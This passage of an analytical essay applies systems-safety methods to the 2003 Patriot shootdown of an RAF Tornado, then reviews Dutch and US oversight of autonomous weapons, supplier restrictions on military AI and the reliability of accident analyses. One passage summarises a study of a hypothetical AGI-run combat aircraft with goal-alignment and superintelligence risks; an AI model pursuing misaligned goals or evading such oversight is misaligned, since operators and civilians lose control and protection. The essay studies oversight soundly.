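The Patriot's software compared each object's flight path and other features with stored criteria. Because Patriots are used worldwide, the programmers had made the criteria broad enough to cover many different anti-radiation missiles, and the descending Tornado met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

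A reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented the classification. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery sent Mode 4 queries correctly, but there is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during its mission. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The crew had checked that the switches were in the right position, and some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, so they had no reason to think anything was wrong.

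The battery could not have used Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. McCarthy regards these codes as a second check, and the board concluded that their absence had made the accident more likely. But both modes depend on a reply from the aircraft's transponder. Loading the codes would have helped if the fault was confined to Mode 4, but not if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder. An independent check would have needed another source, such as a radar operator who had tracked the Tornado out of Iraq.

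The battery had no such source, so its crew had only their own radar picture. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, which left it without a data link to its battalion headquarters. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

### Going up the levels

Step six takes the analyst from the battery to Qatar. McCarthy describes failures at every level but does not sort them into missing and nominal controllers. Applying that test to his account and the Ministry's gives these results:

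| Controller | Constraint to enforce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | Fire only at hostile targets | Nominal. The crew could hold fire, but had one failed means of identification and a false picture |
| Tornado crew | Make sure the aircraft identifies itself, or follow the procedure for a failed transponder | Nominal. The cockpit gave no warning of the fault |
| Patriot battalion, during the engagement | Tell the crew what the object is | Nominal. There was no data link, and the voice relay was too slow |
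| Patriot battalion, before the engagement | Get the Mode 1 codes to the battery | Uncertain. The voice relay may have been good enough for this |
| No clear owner | Fit the missile criteria to the threat from Iraq | Missing, as far as the two accounts show |
| RAF wing | Check the transponder before and just after take-off | Uncertain. The ground crew checked Mode 4 only, and a missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault |
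| No clear owner | Notice later in the flight that the aircraft is not replying | Missing |
| Land command | Tell batteries about friendly aircraft nearby | Nominal for this battery, which had no data link |
| Air command | Keep approach routes clear of the batteries' fields of fire | Responsible for the airspace, but the routes did not allow for the batteries. Nominal if it lacked their positions |
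| Joint headquarters | Make the air and land commands coordinate | Had the authority. What it knew is uncertain |
| No clear owner | Restrict a battery that has lost its other means of identification | Missing |

The crew's entry needs some defence, because they had a minute, much longer than the ten seconds the operator of the loitering munitions had. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew therefore had the authority and perhaps the time to avoid the mistake. But their training had emphasised reacting quickly and engaging early, and had not covered false alarms. They also believed that the missile was coming for them, so they had little reason to doubt the information on the screen and wait for something better.

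The battalion could not help identify an object that would arrive within a minute, because that required a fast link and the relay could not provide one. Loading codes or changing the missile criteria, however, can be done over hours. McCarthy points out that the battalion could have sent instructions about the criteria by voice, and that the crew could have typed them in. Any judgment of the battalion should therefore separate what it was unable to do from what it may have neglected.

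On the criteria, McCarthy faults the battery's procedures, the battalion's instructions and the joint headquarters' policies. The most likely explanation for the same omission at all three levels is that nobody had given the job to any of them.

The last row of the table matters most. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to defend itself even when it was cut off, and the crew followed them. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed. If a battery with only one means of identification had been allowed to fire only at ballistic missiles, the Tornado would have been protected, but the crew would have been exposed to a real anti-radiation missile. Someone had to weigh those two dangers, but neither McCarthy nor the Ministry records that anyone did.

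### Coordination and drift

In step seven, McCarthy groups the coordination problems under transponder codes, use of the airspace, and sharing of the air picture. The clearest problem is the use of the airspace, for which both commands had liaison officers. The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures for its approach, and the board thought it might have taken a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriots were and where their missiles could reach.

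McCarthy's eighth step, on changes over time, is his weakest. He names the transponder fault, the missing codes and the missing data link, but these are recent breakdowns, unlike the slow change in how AWACS crews handled helicopters. A report he had already summarised contains a better example. In it, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's record in the war and found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly. The Board was not greatly surprised, because training exercises had shown the same problem many times, but it remained puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. The military had kept relying on its main safeguard against friendly fire despite these repeated failures, which is drift in Rasmussen's sense.

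McCarthy ends with nine recommendations. Engineers should change the Tornado's transponder so that every kind of failure triggers a warning. Ground crews should test all modes before take-off, and controllers should query the aircraft again at every handover. Whoever writes approach procedures should take missile batteries into account, and the Army should review whether to let a battery operate when cut off. He also wants crews to learn to classify targets themselves and overrule the software when it is wrong.

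### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Learning to overrule the software would have helped a great deal in this war because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in 30 days and nine ballistic missile engagements. It rounds this to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy target, though the ratio is closer to 4,600.

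At such a ratio, even a very accurate system produces many false alarms. Suppose that it recognises every real missile and takes a fraction *f* of friendly flights for missiles. The share of alarms that are real is then

9 / (9 + 41,000*f*).

| Friendly flights taken for missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
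| 1 in 100,000 | Fewer than 1 | 96% |

A system that judged 999 out of 1,000 friendly flights correctly would still be wrong in about four out of five of its alarms. Its operators could be right that it almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile, yet badly overestimate how likely an alarm was to be correct.

The ratio also explains why the Army trained crews to trust the system. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. If an enemy had fired 1,000 missiles during the same 41,000 flights, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have produced 41 false alarms, but 96 per cent of all alarms would have been real. Crews would then have had much more reason to trust the same software than they did in the actual war.

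Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, so two of these eleven targets were friendly. The true error rate is unknown, since crews may have dismissed other false alarms. In a third incident, an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter before the attack, so a false alarm can endanger the battery too.

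Two shootdowns were very few compared with the number of chances for error. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units had been able to see every flight, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. This is an upper limit, because no unit could see the whole theatre. But the large number of chances is why the Defense Science Board warned that even very improbable failures could lead to friendly fire.

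For the Tornado, the calculation is too favorable to the software in one respect. The nine real targets were ballistic missiles, but the crew saw an alarm for an anti-radiation missile, and the Defense Science Board's summary mentions no attack by one. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at the Patriots, every such alarm was false, however rare. Tightening the criteria to match Iraq's weapons would then have reduced the battery's protection very little.

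A second identification check helps only if it fails independently of the first. If the system made 41 mistakes and an independent check caught nine out of ten of them, about four would remain. If both checks depended on the same transponder, a broken transponder would cause both to fail.

### What CAST added to the RAF board's findings

The RAF board looked beyond the crew and listed eight contributory factors, including the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the battery's isolation and the approach routes. McCarthy's CAST analysis did not uncover a hidden cause. Nearly all of its facts come from the Ministry's account of the board's findings.

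It did arrange the facts by who could have acted on them, which turned some findings into more useful recommendations. For example, the board had noted that only Mode 4 was checked on the ground. McCarthy asks who performs such checks and points out that a ground crew testing an aircraft against the codes it has just loaded will not notice if those codes are wrong. He therefore wants someone with a separate source of codes to do the test. He also wants a fallback for sending threat information when the data link is down, because he treats that link as part of a control loop.

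The comparison is not quite fair to the board. The Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* is a version of the full inquiry for non-specialists. It includes only five of the board's twelve recommendations, along with three from the RAF commander who reviewed the board's work, so the board may have thought of some of McCarthy's improvements first.

McCarthy also reports two of the board's findings without making a separate recommendation for either. The board judged that the instructions for flying without a working transponder were misleading and that the rules of engagement were too weak. McCarthy's control structure covers only the operation of the weapons and leaves out the people who developed them. Yet engineers had designed a cockpit warning that missed some power failures, and others had written the broad missile criteria. If he had included development, he would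 have had to ask who was supposed to check these decisions.

### Where McCarthy had to guess

McCarthy knows less about the higher levels of the control structure than about the lower ones. He can say that the battery's crew believed they were under attack. But he writes only that it is "possible" that the battalion's staff expected the transponders to be enough, and that it is "unclear" whether they considered the danger to friendly aircraft at all. He cannot explain why the liaison officers achieved so little, and says only that such breakdowns are not uncommon among multinational forces. He suggests several reasons why the missile unit at the air base reported no fault, including a fault in its own equipment, but has no evidence for choosing between them.

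McCarthy states other guesses as facts, which makes them harder to spot. The board thought that the poor connection to headquarters "might have contributed" to the absence of Mode 1 codes, but McCarthy at one point writes that the missing data link meant that the codes were not loaded. He also calls the decision to let the battery operate alone a conscious one, and describes the Tornado as diving rapidly in a "combat landing". The Ministry mentions neither detail in its account, and says only that the pilot had just begun to descend. The dive matters because a steep one would make the software's mistake, and the battery crew's trust in the software, easier to understand.

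These gaps are especially damaging to a CAST analysis, whose main purpose is to explain why people at each level acted as they did. For the levels above the battery, McCarthy often has to infer a controller's beliefs from what the controller failed to do. The analysis therefore provides good questions to ask the battalion and the two commands, but its account of what their officers were thinking is much less reliable.

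### If the battery had fired by itself

SpaceNews read the Defense Science Board's summary as a finding that the Patriots had been given too much autonomy, and the Board did ask for more operator involvement and control. But on the night of 22 March, operators already had formal control. They looked at the alarm, had a minute to consider it and fired. A battery that fired automatically at anything meeting its criteria would have shot down the same aircraft, perhaps a little sooner. More control would have helped only if the crew had also had another source of information and some practice in doubting the first. The Board did also call for a better air picture and different training.

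Removing the crew would still have changed who decided how long to wait before firing. A crew that doubts an alarm can wait, and waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. An automatic battery waits only if someone has programmed it to. This need not be worse, since software can hold fire until the last safe moment, which a crew afraid for their lives may not manage. But a designer or headquarters would have to decide in advance, for every battery, how long to wait.

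Automatic batteries with the same criteria would also all make the same mistake each time an aircraft flew the same approach, until somebody changed the software. Two human crews may judge the same symbol differently, and one that heard about a shootdown the day before may hesitate. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, every one of the 41 false alarms would lead to an automatic launch if the target was within reach. Feedback from the first shootdown would therefore have to reach someone with the power to stop all the batteries before the next flight came in to land.

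This makes the missing controllers in the table more important. A crew might make up for criteria that nobody has tightened or a battery that nobody has restricted. Without a crew, the designers could build some of the missing constraints into the weapon, for example by programming a battery to stop firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles whenever it loses its data link. But an enemy who learned of this rule could jam the link and then attack the radar with a real anti-radiation missile.

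## Gaps in how armed forces now oversee autonomous weapons

The gaps around the Patriot battery became known after its missile killed two airmen. An analyst can look for such gaps earlier by applying the test for missing and nominal controllers to an armed force's existing arrangements. Two researchers have nearly done this for the Netherlands. The United States is harder to assess because its government changed many of the relevant offices and rules in 2025 and 2026.

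### Nine cells of Dutch oversight

Ilse Verdiesen, whose doctoral research the Royal Netherlands Army supported, developed the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework with the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. The framework is a grid whose rows are layers of control. The technical layer contains the weapon, its settings and its effects. In the sociotechnical layer, commanders and operators direct the weapon, and in the governance layer, institutions supervise the commanders and operators. The columns are the periods before, during and after use. For conventional weapons, the three researchers found that the Dutch forces had some form of control in every cell:

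| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | UN or NATO mandate for the mission | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| Sociotechnical | Rules of engagement, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who can control the release of a weapon | Report on each use of a weapon, which the military police send to the public prosecutor |
| Technical | Setting for how much control people keep over the weapon | Guidance in flight, for weapons that have it | Damage assessment |

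Oversight of an autonomous weapon has two gaps while the weapon is in use. In the sociotechnical layer, nobody does the forward air controller's job, because the weapon chooses its own actions after launch. In the governance layer, the armed forces run the targeting process themselves, and no independent institution monitors the weapon during use.

The sociotechnical gap follows partly from how Dutch government advisers define an autonomous weapon. Their definition requires that nobody can stop the attack after launch, which rules out an ongoing human controller. Under the broader definition, a Phalanx gun or the invented loitering munitions would have somebody in that cell of the grid. The grid cannot show whether that person is a nominal controller, because it records that a control exists but not whether the four conditions are met.

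The governance gap is more informative, although it also exists in conventional air campaigns, which no independent institution monitors strike by strike. But a conventional campaign has people in the cell below who can hold fire when something looks wrong.

The grid also showed that lessons from one mission often fail to reach the mandate for the next, whatever the weapon, because the Dutch government evaluates the mission but the UN or NATO writes the next mandate. This gap matters more when people exercise most of their control before launch, because lessons left out of the next mandate or set of orders then have few other chances to change what the weapon does.

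### Watching the weapon from outside

*Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024) proposes a method called the Glass Box to fill the gaps. Before a mission, the people involved in the deployment, ideally including lawyers and operators, turn broad values into norms and then into testable requirements. For example, lawfulness becomes a duty to obey flight rules, which becomes a maximum height. During the mission, people or software check the weapon's behaviour against the requirements. Software might, for instance, flag a weapon that leaves its planned path. Afterwards, a body with the power to demand an explanation reviews what happened, and its findings shape the requirements for the next mission.

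Verdiesen treats the weapon's software as a black box because manufacturers often keep it secret and the people who must respond to an alarm may lack the training to understand it. The requirements apply to operators as well as machines, so a monitor would also detect a launch without the necessary approval.

Such a monitor could immediately report that one of the hypothetical munitions had left its search area. But unless somebody could then disarm the munition, the report could only affect later missions. A dive on a bus would be harder to recognise as a problem, because it looks like any other dive until somebody identifies the vehicle. Verdiesen also accepts that thorough checks can delay operations, so an organisation may have to run some of them only at random intervals. Her simulation covers planning before a flight and evaluation after it, so oversight during the flight, when both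 gaps occur, is the least developed.

Verdiesen's proposal for feeding lessons back to the start of the process is more promising. Several states have a procedure for the Article 36 legal review of new weapons, although very few have a formal review mechanism. She proposes that a review committee of this kind receive the findings from past missions and act on them, which would give the task to a named body. The committee would have real control only if it also received reports from the field and could withdraw approvals it had already given.

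### Eleven interviews in the Netherlands

*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, applied the framework to the Royal Netherlands Army. It drew on three policy documents and interviews with eleven people from the operational, legal and technical sides of the Dutch military. Schipper found that the army had embedded the law of armed conflict and clear lines of responsibility deeply in its culture, but that autonomous weapons exposed three weaknesses.

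The army can carry out only a limited legal review before using an autonomous weapon. During targeting, people would hand decisions to weapons that cannot reliably do what the law requires. After use, reviewers would find it harder to hold anyone to account. The lawyers who review a weapon beforehand have authority but lack a good model of how it will behave. The weapon has the power to act, but its model of who is a lawful target is also poor. Reviewers after use lack feedback about why the weapon acted as it did, and a conscientious culture does not supply the information missing at any of these stages.

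Schipper concluded that the framework was useful for locating such gaps but did not prescribe how to close them. The Glass Box helped only in part, because it can turn a height limit into something a monitor can check but is harder to apply to the legal duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm. Schipper therefore wants armies to examine the inner workings that Verdiesen treated as a black box, and to invest in testing, control of data and cooperation with manufacturers. The two positions can be reconciled, since outside observation is enough to enforce limits on area and time, but finding out why a munition mistook a bus for a radar vehicle requires looking inside it.

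Eleven interviews in one country are a small sample. Nobody had used the framework in real operations, so the thesis is better evidence of where informed people expect problems than of how often problems occur.

### A safety net built from real incidents

CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, studied attacks that had gone wrong and found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible in Afghanistan. People made those errors, and some had plenty of time to identify the target.

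In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone in Uruzgan province watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts elsewhere told the crew that they could see children. The analysts had no direct link to the American troops on the ground, and the troops never learned of the message. The troops called in helicopters, and the attack caused 23 civilian casualties. Humans had a great deal of control over this strike by the usual tests, but communication failed between the drone crew and the people who made the decision.

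CNA describes a Patriot shootdown in April 2003 that involved something closer to an autonomous weapon. The system had misclassified an American Navy fighter as a ballistic missile. An operator ordered the firing units into operating mode without having examined the available information on the track. A few seconds later, the system engaged the aircraft by itself and killed the pilot. A radar aircraft had been tracking the fighter as friendly, but nobody had connected its track with the Patriot's. CNA lists other ways the death could have been prevented, including placing the battery elsewhere and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

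From such cases CNA argues that the UN talks should focus more on preventing mistaken attacks, by whatever means, and less on who makes the final decision. It proposes a "safety net" of good targeting practice, policy and testing, and would first use autonomous weapons where civilians are rare, such as under water. Its best evidence comes from Afghanistan after 2009, when the international force began to study normal civilian life in an area before operations and to place snipers in advance, which reduced the need for heavy weapons. Operators then had fewer decisions to make under pressure, and civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the missions. The war was changing over the same period, so other causes may have contributed, but the explanation is plausible.

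The cases give less support to removing the last human check. In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles, because the clothes suggested that they were women. By then it was too late for many of the victims, but an autonomous weapon would have stopped only if somebody had foreseen this clue and programmed the weapon to respond to it.

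CNA's emphasis on outcomes also requires someone to measure them. Many people expected drones to harm fewer civilians than crewed aircraft because drones had sharp cameras and small weapons. In another comparison in CNA's study, analysts counted the incidents in Afghanistan for one period and found a rate ten times higher for drones, which they traced to a complicated command structure and poor information sharing. Without the count, the armed forces would probably have kept trusting the drones' specifications.

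### Directive 3000.09 and its waivers

The United States has since changed several parts of this net. Its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and specifies which weapons need an extra senior review before development. As Lawfare points out, it bans none, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe it does. The Department of Defense's 2023 version includes a flow chart to help officials work out whether a weapon needs this review.

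A review by senior officials could be a strong controller, since they can refuse approval before anyone builds the weapon. It is hard to tell whether it has worked as one. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Perhaps no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or perhaps officials had waived the review. The deputy defence secretary may waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need", which is also when developers have had the least time to test.

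Congress has strengthened the feedback about such waivers by requiring the defence secretary to inform the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing one, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must give the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The committees can then ask questions or withhold money, but they cannot count on preventing the first use, because an army can launch a weapon well within 30 days.

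On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The official reason for the annual review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), is "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". Rasmussen's observation that rules change more slowly than technology supports this reasoning. A yearly review would keep the rule-makers' process model more current, provided they learn what has gone wrong in the field. It would also give officials under pressure to field weapons a yearly chance to loosen the rules.

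Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the first revision. He feared that a hurried change would make attacks on friendly troops and civilians more likely, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy might exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. An analyst who left relations with host countries off the list of losses would miss this scenario.

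The rewrite also reopens the question of which systems the rules cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, proposes updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Under this wider definition, more of the programs that propose targets would need review, so the change would strengthen control only if the reviewers' staff grew too.

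### Testers, lawyers and civilian-harm staff

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would require autonomous weapons to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. It would also require that controllers receive adequate monitoring data and that the systems record how they selected targets. A central repository would hold records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

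These provisions address the power to act and the ability to observe, which the usual phrases about human judgement leave vague. The repository would be especially valuable because drift causes near misses long before it causes a disaster. The draft's wording on human judgement is weaker, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not detail what that judgement would look like. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion, and in the summer of 2026 it was still uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

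The Senate draft gives the Pentagon's operational testing office the task of ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the office cut to 46 people, saying an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work there. The office exists to provide an independent check on the Army, Navy and Air Force, which want the weapons they test, though some of its work may well have duplicated theirs. If it has to do a larger task with a third of the money, it is likely to become a nominal controller.

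Legal advice changed too. In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and told reporters that he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Military lawyers still advise commanders, so this constraint still has a controller, but the dismissals affect how freely the lawyers use their authority. A lawyer who has seen superiors lose their posts may object less often, and a control diagram would not show that change.

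The Pentagon also moved in 2025 to close its main office for reducing civilian harm. Hegseth has described the wider shift as "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Staff who investigate civilian deaths are part of the feedback channel from the target area to the planners, and CNA could not have made its drone comparison without such work. In June 2026, Gallego asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body for these weapons, had anyone dedicated to addressing civilian harm during development, testing and fielding. If it has no one, no specialist controller enforces the constraint against killing civilians at the stage where designers make many of the decisions.

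### Suppliers with conditions of their own

A company that supplies an AI model to an armed force is also a controller if it restricts what the force does with the model. It can do this by writing limits into the contract, training the model to refuse certain tasks or, if it still has access, switching the model off.

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. On the same day, the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy with the stated aim of accelerating American "military AI dominance" (Department of War, 2026). The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

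Trump's memorandum of 5 June then made the government's position general policy. It bars suppliers from disabling deployed models without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The rewritten directive is to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

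A supplier's remote off-switch raises a serious concern about the chain of command. A supplier that switched off a ship's defences during a missile attack would be giving an unsafe order, and the crew would have no time to contest it. Suppliers are also poorly placed to judge individual strikes, because they may not see how a classified customer uses the model and cannot know the military situation. Removing the off-switch therefore prevents one kind of conflict between controllers.

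A supplier sets contractual restrictions on an AI model's use months in advance, and often knows better than the buyer what the model does badly. If a company refuses to let its model choose targets because the model makes too many mistakes, the company is acting as a controller with a good process model and enforcing a safety constraint. The government can overrule the refusal, but another controller must then enforce the constraint.

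Under "any lawful use" terms, military lawyers do part of this work by deciding which uses are lawful. Testers must judge whether the model is reliable, since a use may be lawful in principle before the model is good enough for it. Both groups had recently lost senior people or resources. A company can still refuse to sell, but a less cautious competitor may take the contract, so the refusal protects civilians only if the competitor's model is no worse.

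### One command for scattered programmes

The Pentagon has also been reorganizing the offices that buy and use these weapons. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth created a manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who answers directly to the Pentagon's top leadership. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability.

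Officials want to bring scattered drone programmes under one headquarters and remove obstacles to buying cheap drones in large numbers. In both friendly-fire cases from Iraq, separate chains of command failed to coordinate. A single headquarters could address this weakness by setting common procedures and collecting incident reports in one place. The memo also orders the services to create careers in robotics, which should in time produce operators who understand their weapons better.

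The mission statement, however, is about building forces rapidly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy lose more money than the United States does. Rasmussen expected similar pressures to push an organisation towards the boundary of safe practice. A mission statement need not list every safety duty, and the detailed guidance may cover them. The more important question is who outside the command can stop it from fielding a weapon.

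The Senate committee's draft would also create a robotics command, but its forces would go into operations through other combatant commands. Those commanders could then object to a weapon that did not suit their area. Under the Pentagon's plan, much depends on the authority the new headquarters receives. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary laws. The new command could then begin work before legislators had set any limits on it.

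### The UN talks as an absent top level

A treaty could constrain all these national arrangements, but the review conference of November 2026 left none in place for at least two more years. Even if most states agreed on a constraint, the convention would be a weak controller, because its consensus rule lets any state that the constraint would bind block it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives one American reason for keeping the option open, that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

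Much of the argument in Geneva has been about how much control a human must have over each attack. The government experts who meet in 2027 and 2028 could also draft requirements for specific kinds of feedback, such as records of target selection and reports of near misses. They could also start with legal reviews. Verdiesen counts at least nine states with a procedure for these reviews, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, but there is no common standard for what reviewers must examine or whether they must review a weapon again after it has killed the wrong people.

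## How far the results of such an analysis can be trusted

When an analyst reports that a controller is missing, the armed force may lack one, or the analyst may have overlooked the person who does the job. A different analyst might have drawn a different diagram and reported a different gap. A ministry that pays to fix such gaps, or a committee that reviews a new weapon, therefore needs to know how much the findings depend on the analyst.

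### Hazard analyses of military drones

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to one operator supervising several drones. The operator states the mission's aims, a program turns them into a plan for the whole fleet, and the operator approves or rejects it. The US Army funded the work, and Leveson was a co-author. The paper describes the system only in outline, so that designers of many different drones could use the results early. It identifies 130 scenarios that could lead to a loss, and derives 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers to answer.

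The published examples concern approvals that come too late or go out of date. A plan may become urgent while it waits on the operator's screen, with nothing to alert the operator to the change. The program may revise its plan so often that the operator never finishes checking one version before the next arrives. Or the operator may approve a sound plan in good time, and the situation may change before the drones carry it out. Any of these can happen even when the operator is attentive and the software works. One open question is who has to make sure that an approved plan is still appropriate if time passes before the drones act on it. The analysis thus identified a possible missing controller before anyone had built the system.

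The team worked on paper, without operators or aircraft, so the number 130 reflects how thoroughly they searched and does not measure how dangerous such a system would be.

In *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*, a 2019 master's thesis supervised by Leveson, Robertson applied STPA to an autonomous aircraft meant to fly as a fighter pilot's wingman. Earlier analysts of such aircraft had calculated how likely components were to fail, which Robertson argues is a different task from preventing hazards. The thesis covers security as well as safety, since an enemy who obtained the aircraft's imagery or communications could prepare a counterattack.

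In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment observed real operators on a five-day course that certifies people to operate small swarms of drones. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between directing the mission and looking after the aircraft. The researchers used an extension of STPA to check nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication and predictability. Their evidence included voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings.

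Operators sometimes could not tell whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion, particularly when switching roles. Alerts such as "new detection" could overwhelm them, so that they missed cues or responded late. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably and as designed when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators did not understand the automation well enough to be sure which sensor a drone would favour or whether it would continue with its task.

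The detailed analysis covers one session, held in poor visibility on 1 February 2024. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the resulting constraints and training made authority clearer to the operators, but they give no measurements from before and after the changes. They also warn that simulators lack much of the stress and time pressure of real operations, so people who coordinate well in a simulator may not do so in the field.

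Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, looked much further ahead, to an uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities). Instead of STAMP, they used two related methods in which the analyst maps a system's functions, tasks and people, then "breaks" a point or link on the map and asks what could go wrong. They sorted the risks into five kinds: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement (people losing abilities because they leave the work to a machine).

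They argue that existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks, but that conventional safety management had never dealt with goal alignment or superintelligence. They call for controls on the developers, inside the AI and in the wider sociotechnical system. An analyst using STPA could record a misaligned goal as a flaw in how the software decides, but would first have to imagine what that goal might be. Nobody can yet compare the five kinds of risk with experience, because the aircraft is hypothetical.

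### When two analysts study the same accident

All four studies produced plausible findings, but other analysts might not have reached the same ones. The best way to find out is to have several people analyse the same case.

Two studies analysed the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol* with AcciMaps, and two with STAMP. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared the causes they identified. The two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65 per cent and the two AcciMaps by 38 per cent, while the overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 per cent. An earlier version, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), gives 61 per cent for STAMP and 31 per cent for AcciMaps, so even counting the overlaps seems to require some judgement. That version also found that each study's recommendations reflected what its analyst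 knew and cared about. Two studies per method are too few to show how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a larger and more controlled test. Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors analysed the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. They spent an hour on each of three methods: AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method built around a network of tasks. They repeated the exercise four weeks later. The organisers supplied a list of causes, so participants did not have to find them. For the AcciMap, participants placed each cause at a level and drew the links between causes. For CAST, they attached each cause to an order or feedback channel on a ready-made control structure, then classified the failure.

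The researchers scored agreement between two analyses by counting hits *H* (choices that appear in both), false alarms *F* and misses *M* (choices that appear in only one), and correct rejections *R* (choices that appear in neither). They combined these as

(*H* × *R* − *F* × *M*) / √((*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*R* + *F*)(*R* + *M*)).

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. A simple percentage can make agreement look stronger than it is, and the formula corrects this. Suppose two analysts each draw 10 of 100 possible links and have 3 in common. They agree about 86 of the 100, the 3 that both drew and the 83 that neither drew. But their score is only (3 × 83 − 7 × 7) / (10 × 90), or 0.22.

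In the test, the same person's two analyses scored just under 0.5 on average with every method. Different people's analyses had median scores of 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap. The researchers count 0.8 as strong. The hit rate, the share of the choices in one analysis that also appear in the other, shows where the disagreement arose:

| Task | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
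|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: place a cause at a level | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| AcciMap: draw links between causes | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| CAST: attach a cause to an order or feedback channel | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| CAST: classify the failure | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The figures for the same analyst are means and those for different analysts are medians.

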